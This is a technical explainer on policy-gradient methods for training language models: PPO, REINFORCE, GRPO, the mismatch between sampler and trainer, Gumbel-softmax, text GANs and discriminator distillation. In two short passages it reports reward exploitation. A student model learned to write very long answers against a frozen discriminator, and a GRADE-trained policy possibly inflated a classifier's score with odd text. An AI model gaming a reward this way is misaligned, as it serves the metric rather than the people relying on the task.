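PPO keeps up to four models in memory: the policy, the value network, the reference model for the KL penalty, and the reward model. The first two take up far more memory because they are being trained. With Adam, the usual optimizer, each trained parameter needs about 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. A frozen parameter needs only 2. At 7 billion parameters, each trained model therefore takes about 112 GB and each frozen one 14 GB.

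| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value network | Reference, reward model | 252 GB |
| PPO without a value network | Policy | Reference, reward model | 140 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 126 GB |

These totals exclude activations (the intermediate results stored for backpropagation) and the working memory for generating text. PPO needs at least four 80 GB processors, and the other two methods need at least two.

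DPO, which trains on stored pairs of answers, needs 126 GB less memory than PPO, but 112 GB of that saving comes from having no value network. A method can drop the value network and still learn from fresh samples. If it also replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answers, and drops the KL penalty, it needs only the policy's 112 GB, which is less than DPO needs.

### Taking PPO apart

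In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues at the company Cohere asked which parts of PPO were needed to train language models. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and holding helpful, harmless conversations.

They first tested $\lambda$ values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 in the conversation task. The reward was highest at 1, the setting with the most variance and the least bias, and fell with each decrease in $\lambda$. The bias from the value network's errors therefore hurt more than the reduction in variance helped.

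On average, clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time, and training went slightly better without it. Clipping had so little effect partly because the team took only two gradient steps per batch, which gave the policy little chance to move away from the one that generated the answers. Lambert reports 16 steps per batch for DAPO, an open-source training system from 2025, where clipping presumably matters more.

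With $\lambda$ at 1 and no clipping or ratio, PPO reduces to REINFORCE with a value network as its baseline. The team also tried REINFORCE without a value network, using either the running average of past rewards or the leave-one-out average of several answers. GPT-4 then judged how often each policy's answers were better than the reference answers in the dataset:

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Conversation (Pythia) | Conversation (Llama) |
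|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| REINFORCE, value network | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE, running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| REINFORCE, leave-one-out, four answers | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

Ahmadian and colleagues summarize REINFORCE's advantage over PPO as 3.2% to 20.3%. That range refers to the version of REINFORCE with a value network, whose win rates in their table are 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 percentage points higher than PPO's.

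The largest gap probably overstates PPO's disadvantage. In the conversation task with Llama, the PPO policy's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, against 39.1 for REINFORCE with a value network and 60.6 for the leave-one-out version. A judge looking for the more helpful reply will seldom choose one that short, so this PPO run may have gone badly. The team tried two learning rates for PPO and three for the leave-one-out method, and no humans checked GPT-4's verdicts. These doubts apply less to the comparison between the second and third rows. A running average, which takes almost no compute, did at least as well as a second 7-billion-parameter network in all three settings.

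### Why the noise did so little harm

Earlier work in translation had found REINFORCE unstable, but Ahmadian and colleagues argue that pretraining changed the problem. A pretrained and fine-tuned model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so in practice it explores only a small part of its vocabulary. In a Llama model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, they found that after the first token of an answer, the most likely next token had about 60% of the probability and the top 16 had more than 90%.

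The measurement is convincing, but it doesn't show that concentration by itself makes the gradient less noisy. The average squared length of the score function with respect to the logits is $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$. This is almost exactly 1 for a policy that samples uniformly from 32,000 tokens, and at most 0.64 for one that gives its most likely token a probability of 60%. A reduction of about a third, perhaps more if many tokens are nearly certain, hardly explains the difference between failure and success. Many answers also remain possible. At 60% per token, even the most likely 60-token answer has a probability of only about $5 \times 10^{-14}$.

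Pretraining makes a much larger difference to how often the policy produces something worth reinforcing. Suppose that one token at some position earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, and that the policy gives the good token a probability $p$. Without a baseline, the estimate for its logit has a mean of $p(1-p)$ and a variance of $p(1-p)^3$, so reducing the standard error to the size of the gradient takes $(1-p)/p$ draws:

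| Probability of the good token | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 99 |
| 1 in 32,000 (uniform choice) | about 32,000 |
| 3 in a million (typical outside the top 16) | more than 300,000 |

So concentration helps when the good token is already among the policy's most likely tokens and hurts otherwise. Choshen and colleagues simulated the case in the last row for translation. The explanation therefore holds for RLHF as developers usually practise it, where the reward mostly favours behaviour the policy already shows some of the time.

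### GRPO

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had meanwhile introduced GRPO in its DeepSeekMath paper of 2024. GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping but has no value network. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, and the advantage of an answer is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The full objective is the average, over the answers in the group, of

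$$J_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_t \big(L_{i,t} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_{i,t}\big)$$

where $n_i$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens and $L_{i,t}$ is PPO's clipped expression for its token $t$. The KL penalty is a separate term here, whereas PPO normally subtracts it from the reward.

GRPO became famous through DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, reports that DeepSeek's earlier reinforcement learning had depended on supervised data that took a long time to gather. For a preliminary model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the company therefore applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model, with simple rules that rewarded correct answers and the required format. For DeepSeek-R1 itself, it kept the reinforcement learning but began with a small amount of human-designed data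 to fix the form of the output.

Both divisions in GRPO's formulas introduce a bias. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups in which most answers are correct or most are wrong. If four of eight answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles every advantage. If only one is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the division triples them. With a reward model, the division can also remove the size of the gap between scores. When there are two answers per prompt, the better one always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, whether their scores are 5 and 1 or 2.01 and 2.00.

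Dividing by length gives long answers a weaker signal per token. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Each token contributes −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. Long wrong answers are therefore penalised less per token than short ones, while among correct answers the formula favours short ones.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed removing both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". It divides by a fixed constant instead of each answer's length. Lambert shows that the resulting advantage is the leave-one-out advantage multiplied by $(G-1)/G$. He also points out that hard questions that only one answer in the group gets right lose their extra weight, even though they may be the most useful ones to learn from.

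### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

In 2025 and 2026, much of the research on stability turned from these formulas to a mismatch between the program that generates answers and the one that computes gradients. An inference engine such as vLLM and a training framework such as Megatron load the same weights but assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens.

The generation and training engines can compute different probabilities for the same answer because they add numbers in different orders, and sometimes at different precisions, which changes how the results are rounded. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 comes to 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) comes to 2. The engines' weights can also differ. Some tasks take minutes and others take days, so developers run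 generation and training at the same time, and some answers come from a policy that is several updates old.

Supervised fine-tuning tolerates far larger discrepancies, since it can learn from text by a completely different model. REINFORCE is more sensitive because it relies on the score function averaging to zero over the policy's own samples, and this is true only if the sampling probabilities are the ones that the trainer differentiates. Suppose that every answer earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The trainer gives token A a probability of 0.60, but the sampler draws it with a probability of 0.62. The average gradient for A's logit is then

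$$0.62 \times 0.40 - 0.38 \times 0.60 = 0.02$$

instead of zero, and each update makes A a little more likely. The developers copy the new weights to the sampler, which again draws A slightly too often, and the next update pushes in the same direction.

Marek and Ryabinin call this effect drift and consider it the main cause of the instability. They tested this by slightly perturbing the sampler's weights while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the Countdown puzzle. Rewards of 1 and 0 gave the least stable training, as the theory predicts, because the drift is proportional to the average reward. Subtracting the group's mean reward gave the most stable training. This subtraction doesn't remove the drift completely, since the expected advantage is still positive after a promising opening and negative after a mistake.

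The discrepancy is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Because this choice is discrete, a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert and greatly change its probability. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that collapses often began with a few tokens, or even one. Such a token might have a probability above 0.4 in the sampler and about 0.01 in the trainer, while probabilities in the rest of the sequence differed by around 0.001.

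### Attempts at a correction

Importance sampling offers an exact correction. The trainer multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio of its own probability to the sampler's. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show why developers don't use it unmodified. On tokens from a trained mixture-of-experts model, rare but enormous ratios made their bound on the estimator's squared error more than twenty times as large as the bound without correction. The practical methods therefore accept some bias in exchange for lower variance:

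- Truncated importance sampling caps the ratio at a constant, for example 2. Lambert says that the major open-source training frameworks have adopted it.
- IcePop ignores any token whose ratio falls outside a fixed range, such as 0.5 to 5.
- CISPO caps the ratio between policy versions but lets every token keep a gradient, whereas PPO's clipping silences some tokens entirely.
- Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer, their geometric mean.

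GSPO reduces the effect of outlier tokens by taking the geometric mean of the token ratios in an answer. If one token in a 1,000-token answer has a ratio of 40 and the rest have a ratio of 1, the answer's ratio is 1.004. But the usual clipping range is correspondingly narrow, roughly 0.9997 to 1.0004, so this one token could still cause GSPO to discard a good answer.

According to Yu and colleagues, fixed caps on token ratios have a different weakness, which is that they act mostly on unlikely tokens. When the two engines' odds for a token differ by a factor of 2, the ratio can be 1.9 for a token with a probability of 0.1 but only 1.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. They cap the difference in odds instead, and this method had the best average over five mathematics benchmarks on each of three mixture-of-experts models.

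Marek and Ryabinin's score centering removes the drift without ratios. It subtracts the average score function under the sampler, which the trainer can approximate closely from the sampler's 128 most likely tokens at each position. Score centering matched or outperformed the importance-sampling methods when the sampler ran at reduced precision. When the sampler's weights were out of date, combining it with importance sampling worked best. Lambert says many leading laboratories have quietly reported using it.

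Other developers try to reduce the mismatch itself, by running both engines in a more precise number format or by making the trainer reuse the sampler's choice of experts. *Beyond Precision* (2026) questions whether numerical differences fully explain the mismatch. It finds that the mismatch grows during training, and that repeatedly halving the learning rate keeps it at a safe level.

### What developers use now

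Recent technical reports mostly describe some form of GRPO. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with GRPO. It then merged them by on-policy distillation, in which a single model generates text and is trained to match the specialists' probabilities for that text. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a variant of GRPO that corrects for the sampler–trainer mismatch and, like other recent large open systems, has no KL penalty. These reports come from developers that publish their methods, and Anthropic, Google or OpenAI may do things differently.

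Developers have not agreed on how to treat mixture-of-experts models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, warns that token-level ratios explode on such models and recommends GSPO. Yet Xiaomi used token-level ratios for *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), whose larger version has 1.02 trillion parameters. Xiaomi ignored tokens whose ratios fell outside a range, initially 0.2 to 5, made the trainer reuse the sampler's choice of experts, and froze the router, which chooses the experts. In a comparison run with a trainable router, the share of nearly idle experts in one layer rose from 0.5% to 22% within 20 steps. Token-level ratios can evidently work on a very large model if the developers control the routing.

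Xiaomi's algorithm, which it calls GRPO, keeps little of PPO. Its loss multiplies the log-probability of each token by an advantage and a fixed importance weight, which is REINFORCE with a correction for outdated samples. It has no value network, and it replaces PPO's clipping rule with a simple filter on the importance ratios.

The main expense is now generating and grading text rather than the extra network. Each training step used 1,568 prompts with 16 answers each, or about 25,000 rollouts and 3 billion tokens. Reinforcement learning for the larger model cost $2.6 million, and during that stage its score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Generating the answers took 43.8% of the computation and grading them took 12.7%, together more than half.

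## Continuous approximations to sampling, and why they did not take hold in text

GRPO and related methods need thousands of rollouts per step, partly because each answer, however long, yields only one score. A neural reward model could supply much more information, because its derivatives show how the score would respond to a small change in any component of a token's embedding, and a large model has thousands of components per embedding. PPO and GRPO do not use these derivatives, which cannot pass back through the random choice of a token. An obvious remedy is to replace that choice with a smooth approximation during training. Researchers have had good approximations since 2016 and have tried them on text several times, but the large training runs of 2026 still use only the scores.

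### Separating the noise from the weights

Some random quantities need no approximation. To draw a number from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, a program can draw standard noise $\varepsilon$ and compute $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$. The noise doesn't depend on $\mu$, so raising $\mu$ by 0.01 raises the sample by 0.01, and the chain rule can run from a score of the sample back to $\mu$. In general, if the sample is a smooth function $g(\theta, \varepsilon)$ of the weights and the noise, and the reward is smooth too, then

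$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[r(g(\theta,\varepsilon))\big] = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\left[\frac{\partial r}{\partial g}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

The quantity inside the right-hand average is the pathwise gradient. It uses the slope of the reward and often needs far fewer samples than REINFORCE, which uses only the reward's value.

Tokens allow the same separation up to a point. The Gumbel-max trick adds independent noise to every logit and picks the token with the largest sum:

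$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i\,(z_i + g_i), \qquad g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$$

where each $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Noise of this shape follows the Gumbel distribution, and it makes token $i$ win with exactly its softmax probability $p_i$. All the randomness now comes from outside the network. Picking the largest sum is still a step function, but this particular one has a familiar smooth substitute, the softmax.

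Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, made that substitution:

$$\tilde y_i = \frac{e^{(z_i + g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(z_j + g_j)/\tau}}$$

The formula gives every token in the vocabulary a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A program can multiply each token's embedding by its weight, add the results, and pass the sum to the next stage in place of a single token's embedding. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) presents the same construction, developed independently.

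The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the blend comes to a real token. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.60 and token B 0.40, so their log-probabilities are −0.51 and −0.92. The program draws noise of 0.37 for A and 1.03 for B. Adding the noise to the log-probabilities gives −0.14 for A and 0.11 for B, so B wins. The table gives B's weight in the blend and the slope of that weight with respect to B's logit. The last column gives the slope for a tie between the two sums.

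| Temperature | Weight of B | Slope | Slope at a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | almost 0 | 25 |

At a temperature of 5, the slopes are small and steady, but the blend is half A and half B, which the model would never write. At 0.01, the blend is practically a real token, but the slope is practically zero unless the draw is a near-tie. About 1% of draws then contribute three quarters of the average gradient. Similarly, in the earlier example of a single random number, the whole effect of raising A's probability came from the few draws between 0.60 and 0.61.

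Raising the temperature lowers the variance of the gradients but increases their bias. Jang and colleagues advise starting with a high temperature and lowering it to a small value above zero. *The Concrete Distribution* describes the gradients as biased for the original discrete problem but unbiased and low-variance for a similar continuous problem.

### The straight-through estimator

Blends are awkward when the next stage expects real tokens. The straight-through estimator uses the real token to compute the score and the smooth approximation to compute the gradient. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) gave the estimator its name and credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. Combined with Gumbel-softmax, it reads

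$$y = \text{onehot}\big(\arg\max_i \tilde y_i\big) - \text{sg}(\tilde y) + \tilde y$$

Here "onehot" is a list of zeros with a single 1 at the chosen token, and "sg" (stop-gradient) means that a quantity is treated as a constant when differentiating. In the forward calculation the two copies of $\tilde y$ cancel and leave the real token. In the backward calculation only the last term has a nonzero derivative, so the gradient is passed back as if the forward calculation had used the blend.

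This estimator is biased even for a single token. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings 0 and 1, and the reward for a token with embedding $x$ is either $x$ or $x^2$. The two rewards are equal on both tokens, so the expected reward in either case is $p$, the probability of token 1. Its gradient with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.16 whether $p$ is 0.8 or 0.2.

The simplest straight-through estimator multiplies the slope of the reward at the sampled token by the slope of the probability, 0.16. If the reward is $x$, its slope is 1 everywhere, so the estimate is always 0.16, which is correct. If the reward is $x^2$, its slope is 2 at token 1 and 0 at token 0, so the average estimate depends on the probability $p$ of sampling token 1. It is $0.8 \times 2 \times 0.16 = 0.256$ when $p = 0.8$ and $0.2 \times 2 \times 0.16 = 0.064$ when $p = 0.2$.

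| Probability of token 1 | True gradient | Straight-through, reward $x$ | Straight-through, reward $x^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.256 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.064 |

The true gradient depends on the difference in reward between the two tokens, and the straight-through estimator approximates that difference from the slope at one of them. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the literature uses "straight-through" both for the crude method of giving a step function a constant derivative and for a linear approximation to a finite difference. The linear approximation is exact only when the reward is linear.

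The bias can reverse the direction of learning. The reward $3x - 2x^2$ also equals 0 at token 0 and 1 at token 1, but its slopes there are 3 and −1. With $p = 0.8$ the average estimate is −0.032, so training would make the better token less likely. The 2013 paper states that the estimator has the right sign for a single layer of sampled units, but not necessarily through several. The single-layer claim holds if the reward increases throughout the interval from 0 to 1, which $3x - 2x^2$ does not.

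A language reward model has the same weakness in thousands of dimensions. Its training data contain only real tokens, so they don't determine how it behaves between those tokens' embeddings. Two reward models could score every possible text identically and still have quite different slopes at every token. REINFORCE would train the same policy with either model, but any method that differentiates through the tokens would train a different policy with each.

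### Early results on small networks

The estimators can still work in practice. *MuProp* (2015) reports that the straight-through estimator works well despite its heuristic derivation, although the paper's own estimator did significantly better on some tasks. That estimator uses a linear approximation of the reward as a baseline, then adds the baseline's effect back so that the estimate stays unbiased.

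Jang and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. In one task a network had to predict the lower half of a digit from the upper half, and in the other it had to learn to generate digits. The networks made random choices among ten options in their inner layers. Lower losses are better:

| Estimator | Predicting half a digit | Generating digits |
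|---|---|---|
| Score function | 73.1 | 110.6 |
| MuProp | 63.0 | 107.0 |
| Straight-through | 61.8 | 110.9 |
| Gumbel-softmax with straight-through | 59.7 | 107.8 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 59.0 | 101.5 |

The advantage over the score function is large, but the setting favored the approximation. The first network made only 40 random choices per image and the second only 20. More important, the choices formed an internal code with no fixed meaning, and the layers that produced the code were trained together with the layers that received it, so the receiving layers could adapt to blends of choices. In alignment training, the reward model normally stays fixed, and the tokens it receives already have meanings.

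Straight-through Gumbel-softmax has also worked well in scientific simulation. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) applies it to processes in which reactions occur one at a time. The forward simulation remains exact, and the gradients, though biased, were effective for fitting the simulations' parameters. This likely works because the simulation's state is a set of quantities, so a fraction of a reaction has a sensible effect on the result. In text, the point halfway between two words' embeddings has no comparable meaning.

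### Text generators trained against a discriminator

The first large test in text came from attempts to copy a success with images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which produces samples, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real data. The survey *Neural Text Generation* (2018) gives the objective as

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{data}}\big[\log D_\phi(s)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim G_\theta}\big[\log(1 - D_\phi(s))\big]$$

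where $D_\phi(s)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $s$ is real. With images, the discriminator's gradient says how to alter each pixel to make the picture more convincing, and backpropagation carries that information into the generator.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, explained that the recipe fails for text because the gradient specifies a slight change to a word, and the vocabulary probably has no word that differs by that amount. They used REINFORCE instead, with the discriminator's estimate as the reward. They first trained the generator to predict real text in the ordinary way, then alternated between updating the generator and retraining the discriminator on equal numbers of real and generated sequences.

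The discriminator could score only complete sequences, so SeqGAN estimated the value of each word by running the generator to finish the sequence several times from that point and averaging the scores. This gives every word its own reward without a value network, but it takes much more computation. For a 20-word sentence, 16 completions from each position before the last add up to 304 extra completions.

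Kusner and Hernández-Lobato (2016), in *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution*, made the text continuous so that they could train the generator with the discriminator's gradient. Their generator produced blends of characters, with a temperature that fell from 5 to 1 over the first half of training. To stabilize training, they also turned the real text into blends in the same way, which kept the discriminator from recognizing generated text simply because it was a blend.

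The model was trained on only 5,000 short arithmetic expressions, such as x+x-x/x, which used five symbols and had at most 12 characters. Some generated strings came close to the training data, but many of the printed examples break the grammar, for instance by putting two operators side by side. Kusner and Hernández-Lobato presented the work as a proof of concept, and it is weak evidence that the method would work on longer strings.

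Many other text GANs followed, most of them trained with reinforcement learning. Their inventors usually reported better samples than ordinary likelihood training produced. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed that most of these comparisons had left out diversity. A generator that repeats one good sentence gets an excellent score for quality. Any language model can trade diversity for quality by sampling at a lower temperature, so the paper compared the models on both measures over a range of temperatures.

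One standard test used artificial text generated by a known random network, which can compute how plausible each sample is. Likelihood training had a loss of 9.40 on this measure, SeqGAN 8.74, and the best of the other published GANs 6.91. Lowering the likelihood model's sampling temperature to 0.4 reduced its loss to 5.50 without further training. At a temperature near zero, it reached 4.58 by producing the same sequence every time, so a low loss by itself was weak evidence of a good model.

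On news text, the researchers measured quality by overlap with real sentences and repetitiveness by overlap among the generated ones. LeakGAN, a refinement of SeqGAN, scored 0.27 for quality and 0.51 for repetitiveness. The likelihood model at a temperature of 0.8 did better on both, scoring 0.32 and 0.41. Across the full range of temperatures, likelihood training beat every GAN tested, including the team's own improved version, which had received six times as many tuning runs. Two other groups confirmed the result in 2019.

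Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias, the problem that text GANs were meant to cure, does less harm than adversarial training on a non-differentiable objective. The evidence that exposure bias is the lesser problem is better than the evidence that non-differentiability is to blame for the greater one. Their comparison included FM-GAN, which is differentiable throughout and uses no reinforcement learning, and it also did worse than likelihood training, so differentiability alone was evidently not enough.

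Another possible explanation for both failures is that the discriminator added little new information, because it learned from the same real sentences that the likelihood model was already learning from word by word. The best GANs were those that changed least, with long ordinary pretraining and the smallest learning rates. When adversarial training began, the generator's diversity dropped sharply, similar to the peakiness effect Choshen and colleagues saw in translation.

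### Discriminators return, with score-function training

In 2025 researchers revived the discriminator for training a small "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" when only the teacher's text is available, a task where the discriminator does add information. Companies often sell access to a teacher's text but keep its token probabilities private, so developers usually rely on supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. This gives the student no feedback on its own answers.

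In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a discriminator to score the teacher's answer to a prompt above the student's. The discriminator began as a copy of the student with a single-number output, so it was a differentiable network that shared the student's vocabulary. Gumbel-softmax would therefore have been possible in principle, but Ye and colleagues cited the non-differentiability of sampling and trained the student with GRPO, using the discriminator's score as the reward.

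The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and GPT-4o graded the results. Among the students were three versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba:

| Student | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | With discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

The teacher scored 51.7. The differences are small, and the researchers picked the training checkpoint with the best GPT-4o score, but human judges also preferred the adversarially trained students in most comparisons. On three sets of unfamiliar prompts, fine-tuning barely helped and sometimes hurt, while the discriminator method improved results on all three.

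Two experiments help explain why this worked when earlier text GANs had not. Both networks first had a round of ordinary training on the teacher's answers. Without that warm-up for the discriminator, the 7-billion-parameter student's score fell from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below plain fine-tuning. The discriminator also had to keep learning. When the researchers froze it, the student learned within about 300 steps to earn high scores by writing very long answers, of up to 1,300 tokens.

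A discriminator that keeps learning has the opposite fault of adapting too closely to the student's latest behavior. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, proved that the ideal discriminator score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, plus a constant for each prompt. Suppose the teacher gives two kinds of answer 80% and 20% of the time, and the current student does the reverse. The ideal scores then differ by $\log 16$, or 2.77. If recent versions of the student gave each kind half the time, and half of the student answers used to train the discriminator come from those versions, the gap shrinks to 2.01 and the reward changes less in response to any one batch.

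Ma and colleagues tested this half-and-half mixture on two student models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It improved results by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points, and the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance only once during training, compared with six times before. Only the discriminator was trained on the old answers, while the student learned by GRPO from fresh samples.

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, dispensed with the discriminator altogether. Their method, energy-based fine-tuning, asks whether the model's continuations of a text resemble the real continuation on average. A frozen copy of the starting model turns each continuation into a long list of numbers $\phi$, taken from its middle layers. The loss is the squared distance between the average $\phi$ of the model's own continuations and the $\phi$ of the real one. For the $j$-th of $n$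 sampled continuations $\hat y_j$ and the real continuation $y$, this leads to the reward

$$r_j = 2\,\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(y) - \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(\hat y_k)$$

The first term is high if the sample resembles the real text. The second lowers the reward if the samples resemble one another, which protects diversity, where the old GANs were weak. The frozen network is differentiable with respect to its input embeddings, so a pathwise gradient was again an option, but the team used REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline.

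On programming problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they compared it with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning that rewarded code for passing tests. The last column is the ordinary prediction loss on unseen text, where lower is better:

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 16 attempts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 |
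| Reinforcement learning on tests | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 |

Energy-based fine-tuning matched the test-based reward without running any tests. Its prediction loss was low partly because the best runs mixed in some ordinary next-token training, but even without it the loss was only about 0.25. The sampled continuations were only eight tokens long, which limits REINFORCE's variance and makes the result hard to extend to answers of thousands of tokens. Jelassi and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters.

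### GRADE

*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) directly challenged score-function training in alignment by using Gumbel-softmax to carry the reward model's gradient through a whole generated answer. At each position, the program adds Gumbel noise to the 256 largest logits, forms a weighted blend of the corresponding tokens, and feeds it back into the language model to get the next position's logits. The reward model scores the finished sequence, and backpropagation runs from that score through every position to the language model's weights. The version Nel recommends uses straight-through estimation to put real tokens into the forward calculation.

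Nel trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Each continuation had at most 64 tokens, and the reward came from a sentiment classifier. Each method ran for 250 steps with 16 samples per step, or 4,000 rollouts.

| Method | Reward on test prompts | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE with straight-through | 0.763 | 2 hours |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 1 hour |
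| GRADE without straight-through | 0.590 | 2 hours |
| PPO | 0.510 | 1.5 hours |

Nel describes the result as a 50% improvement over PPO. But GRADE with straight-through moved much further from the starting model than REINFORCE did, with a KL divergence of about 10 to 12 against close to zero. The training objective subtracted 0.1 for each unit of divergence, so GRADE's policy incurred a penalty of 1.0 to 1.2 for an advantage of 0.15 in reward. If the plotted divergence is the same quantity as in the loss, REINFORCE scored much better on the full objective, at about 0.6 against roughly −0.3. A policy that far from the starting model may also have learned to raise the classifier's score with odd text, and Nel reports no separate measure of fluency.

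The comparison has other gaps. REINFORCE used a running average of past rewards as its baseline. Nel did not test the leave-one-out method or GRPO, though Ahmadian and colleagues' results suggest both would have performed better. All methods used the same learning rate. REINFORCE took half as long per step, so it could have run twice as many steps in the same time.

Nel attributes GRADE's success to a gradient "variance" 14 times lower than REINFORCE's. The figures given, 0.003 and 0.050, are standard deviations, so the ratio of the variances would be in the hundreds. Neither ratio means much without the size of the gradients, because dividing every gradient by 100 would also divide the standard deviation by 100 without making the estimator more informative.

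In the version without straight-through, gradients exploded, with norms that sometimes exceeded 200, and training reward stayed near 0.35. Nel had planned to lower the temperature from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, but training ended after 250, with the temperature still at 1.82. The language model therefore had to continue from heavily blurred words for the entire run, and each blurred word affected the next. The straight-through version avoided this by using real tokens in the forward calculation.

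GRADE also restricts the choice of grader. A blend is a list of weights over the policy's vocabulary, so a reward model can take it as input only if it has the same vocabulary of tokens. Humans, test suites and graders that write out their reasoning can't use a blend either. Nel acknowledges this restriction and suggests that PPO may remain preferable in such cases.

Pathwise methods are also less convenient to implement. REINFORCE can generate an answer with a fast inference engine that computes no gradients, then compute the log-probabilities of all its tokens in parallel. A pathwise method must store or recompute the intermediate results of every generation step, because the gradient passes back through the steps in sequence. This is manageable for 64 tokens on one processor, but much less so for the billions of tokens in each of Xiaomi's training steps.

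### Long chains and sudden jumps

Even with an ideal reward model, the slope of the reward is not always a better guide than its value. The clearest evidence comes from robotics, where simulators can supply exact derivatives of the physics. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) compared pathwise and score-function gradients in such simulators and identified two conditions in which the pathwise gradient is worse.

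One way the pathwise gradient can fail is when the outcome jumps suddenly. If a robot throws a ball towards a wall, the distance the ball travels changes abruptly at the angle where it just clears the top. The slope on either side of that angle doesn't reflect the jump, so the pathwise gradient is biased, and it can be wrong even when all the samples agree. The derivative through a sampled token is always zero for the same reason.

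Smoothing the jump does not necessarily help. Suppose a programmer replaces it with a ramp of width 0.001. The slope on the ramp is about 1,000, and the pathwise gradient is now correct on average. But if the noise has a spread of 1, fewer than one sample in 2,000 lands on the ramp, and a batch of 100 will usually contain none. The measured gradient and its measured variance are then both zero. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias". Gumbel-softmax at a low temperature behaves the same way, since nearly all its gradient comes from rare near-ties.

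The other condition is a long chain of steps, each of which depends on the one before. The pathwise gradient multiplies the derivatives of all the steps together. If each step magnifies a small change by 10%, 64 steps magnify it about 450 times, and 1,000 steps by a factor of more than $10^{41}$. In a simulation of a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, the variance of the pathwise gradient rose above that of the score-function gradient as the simulation grew longer.

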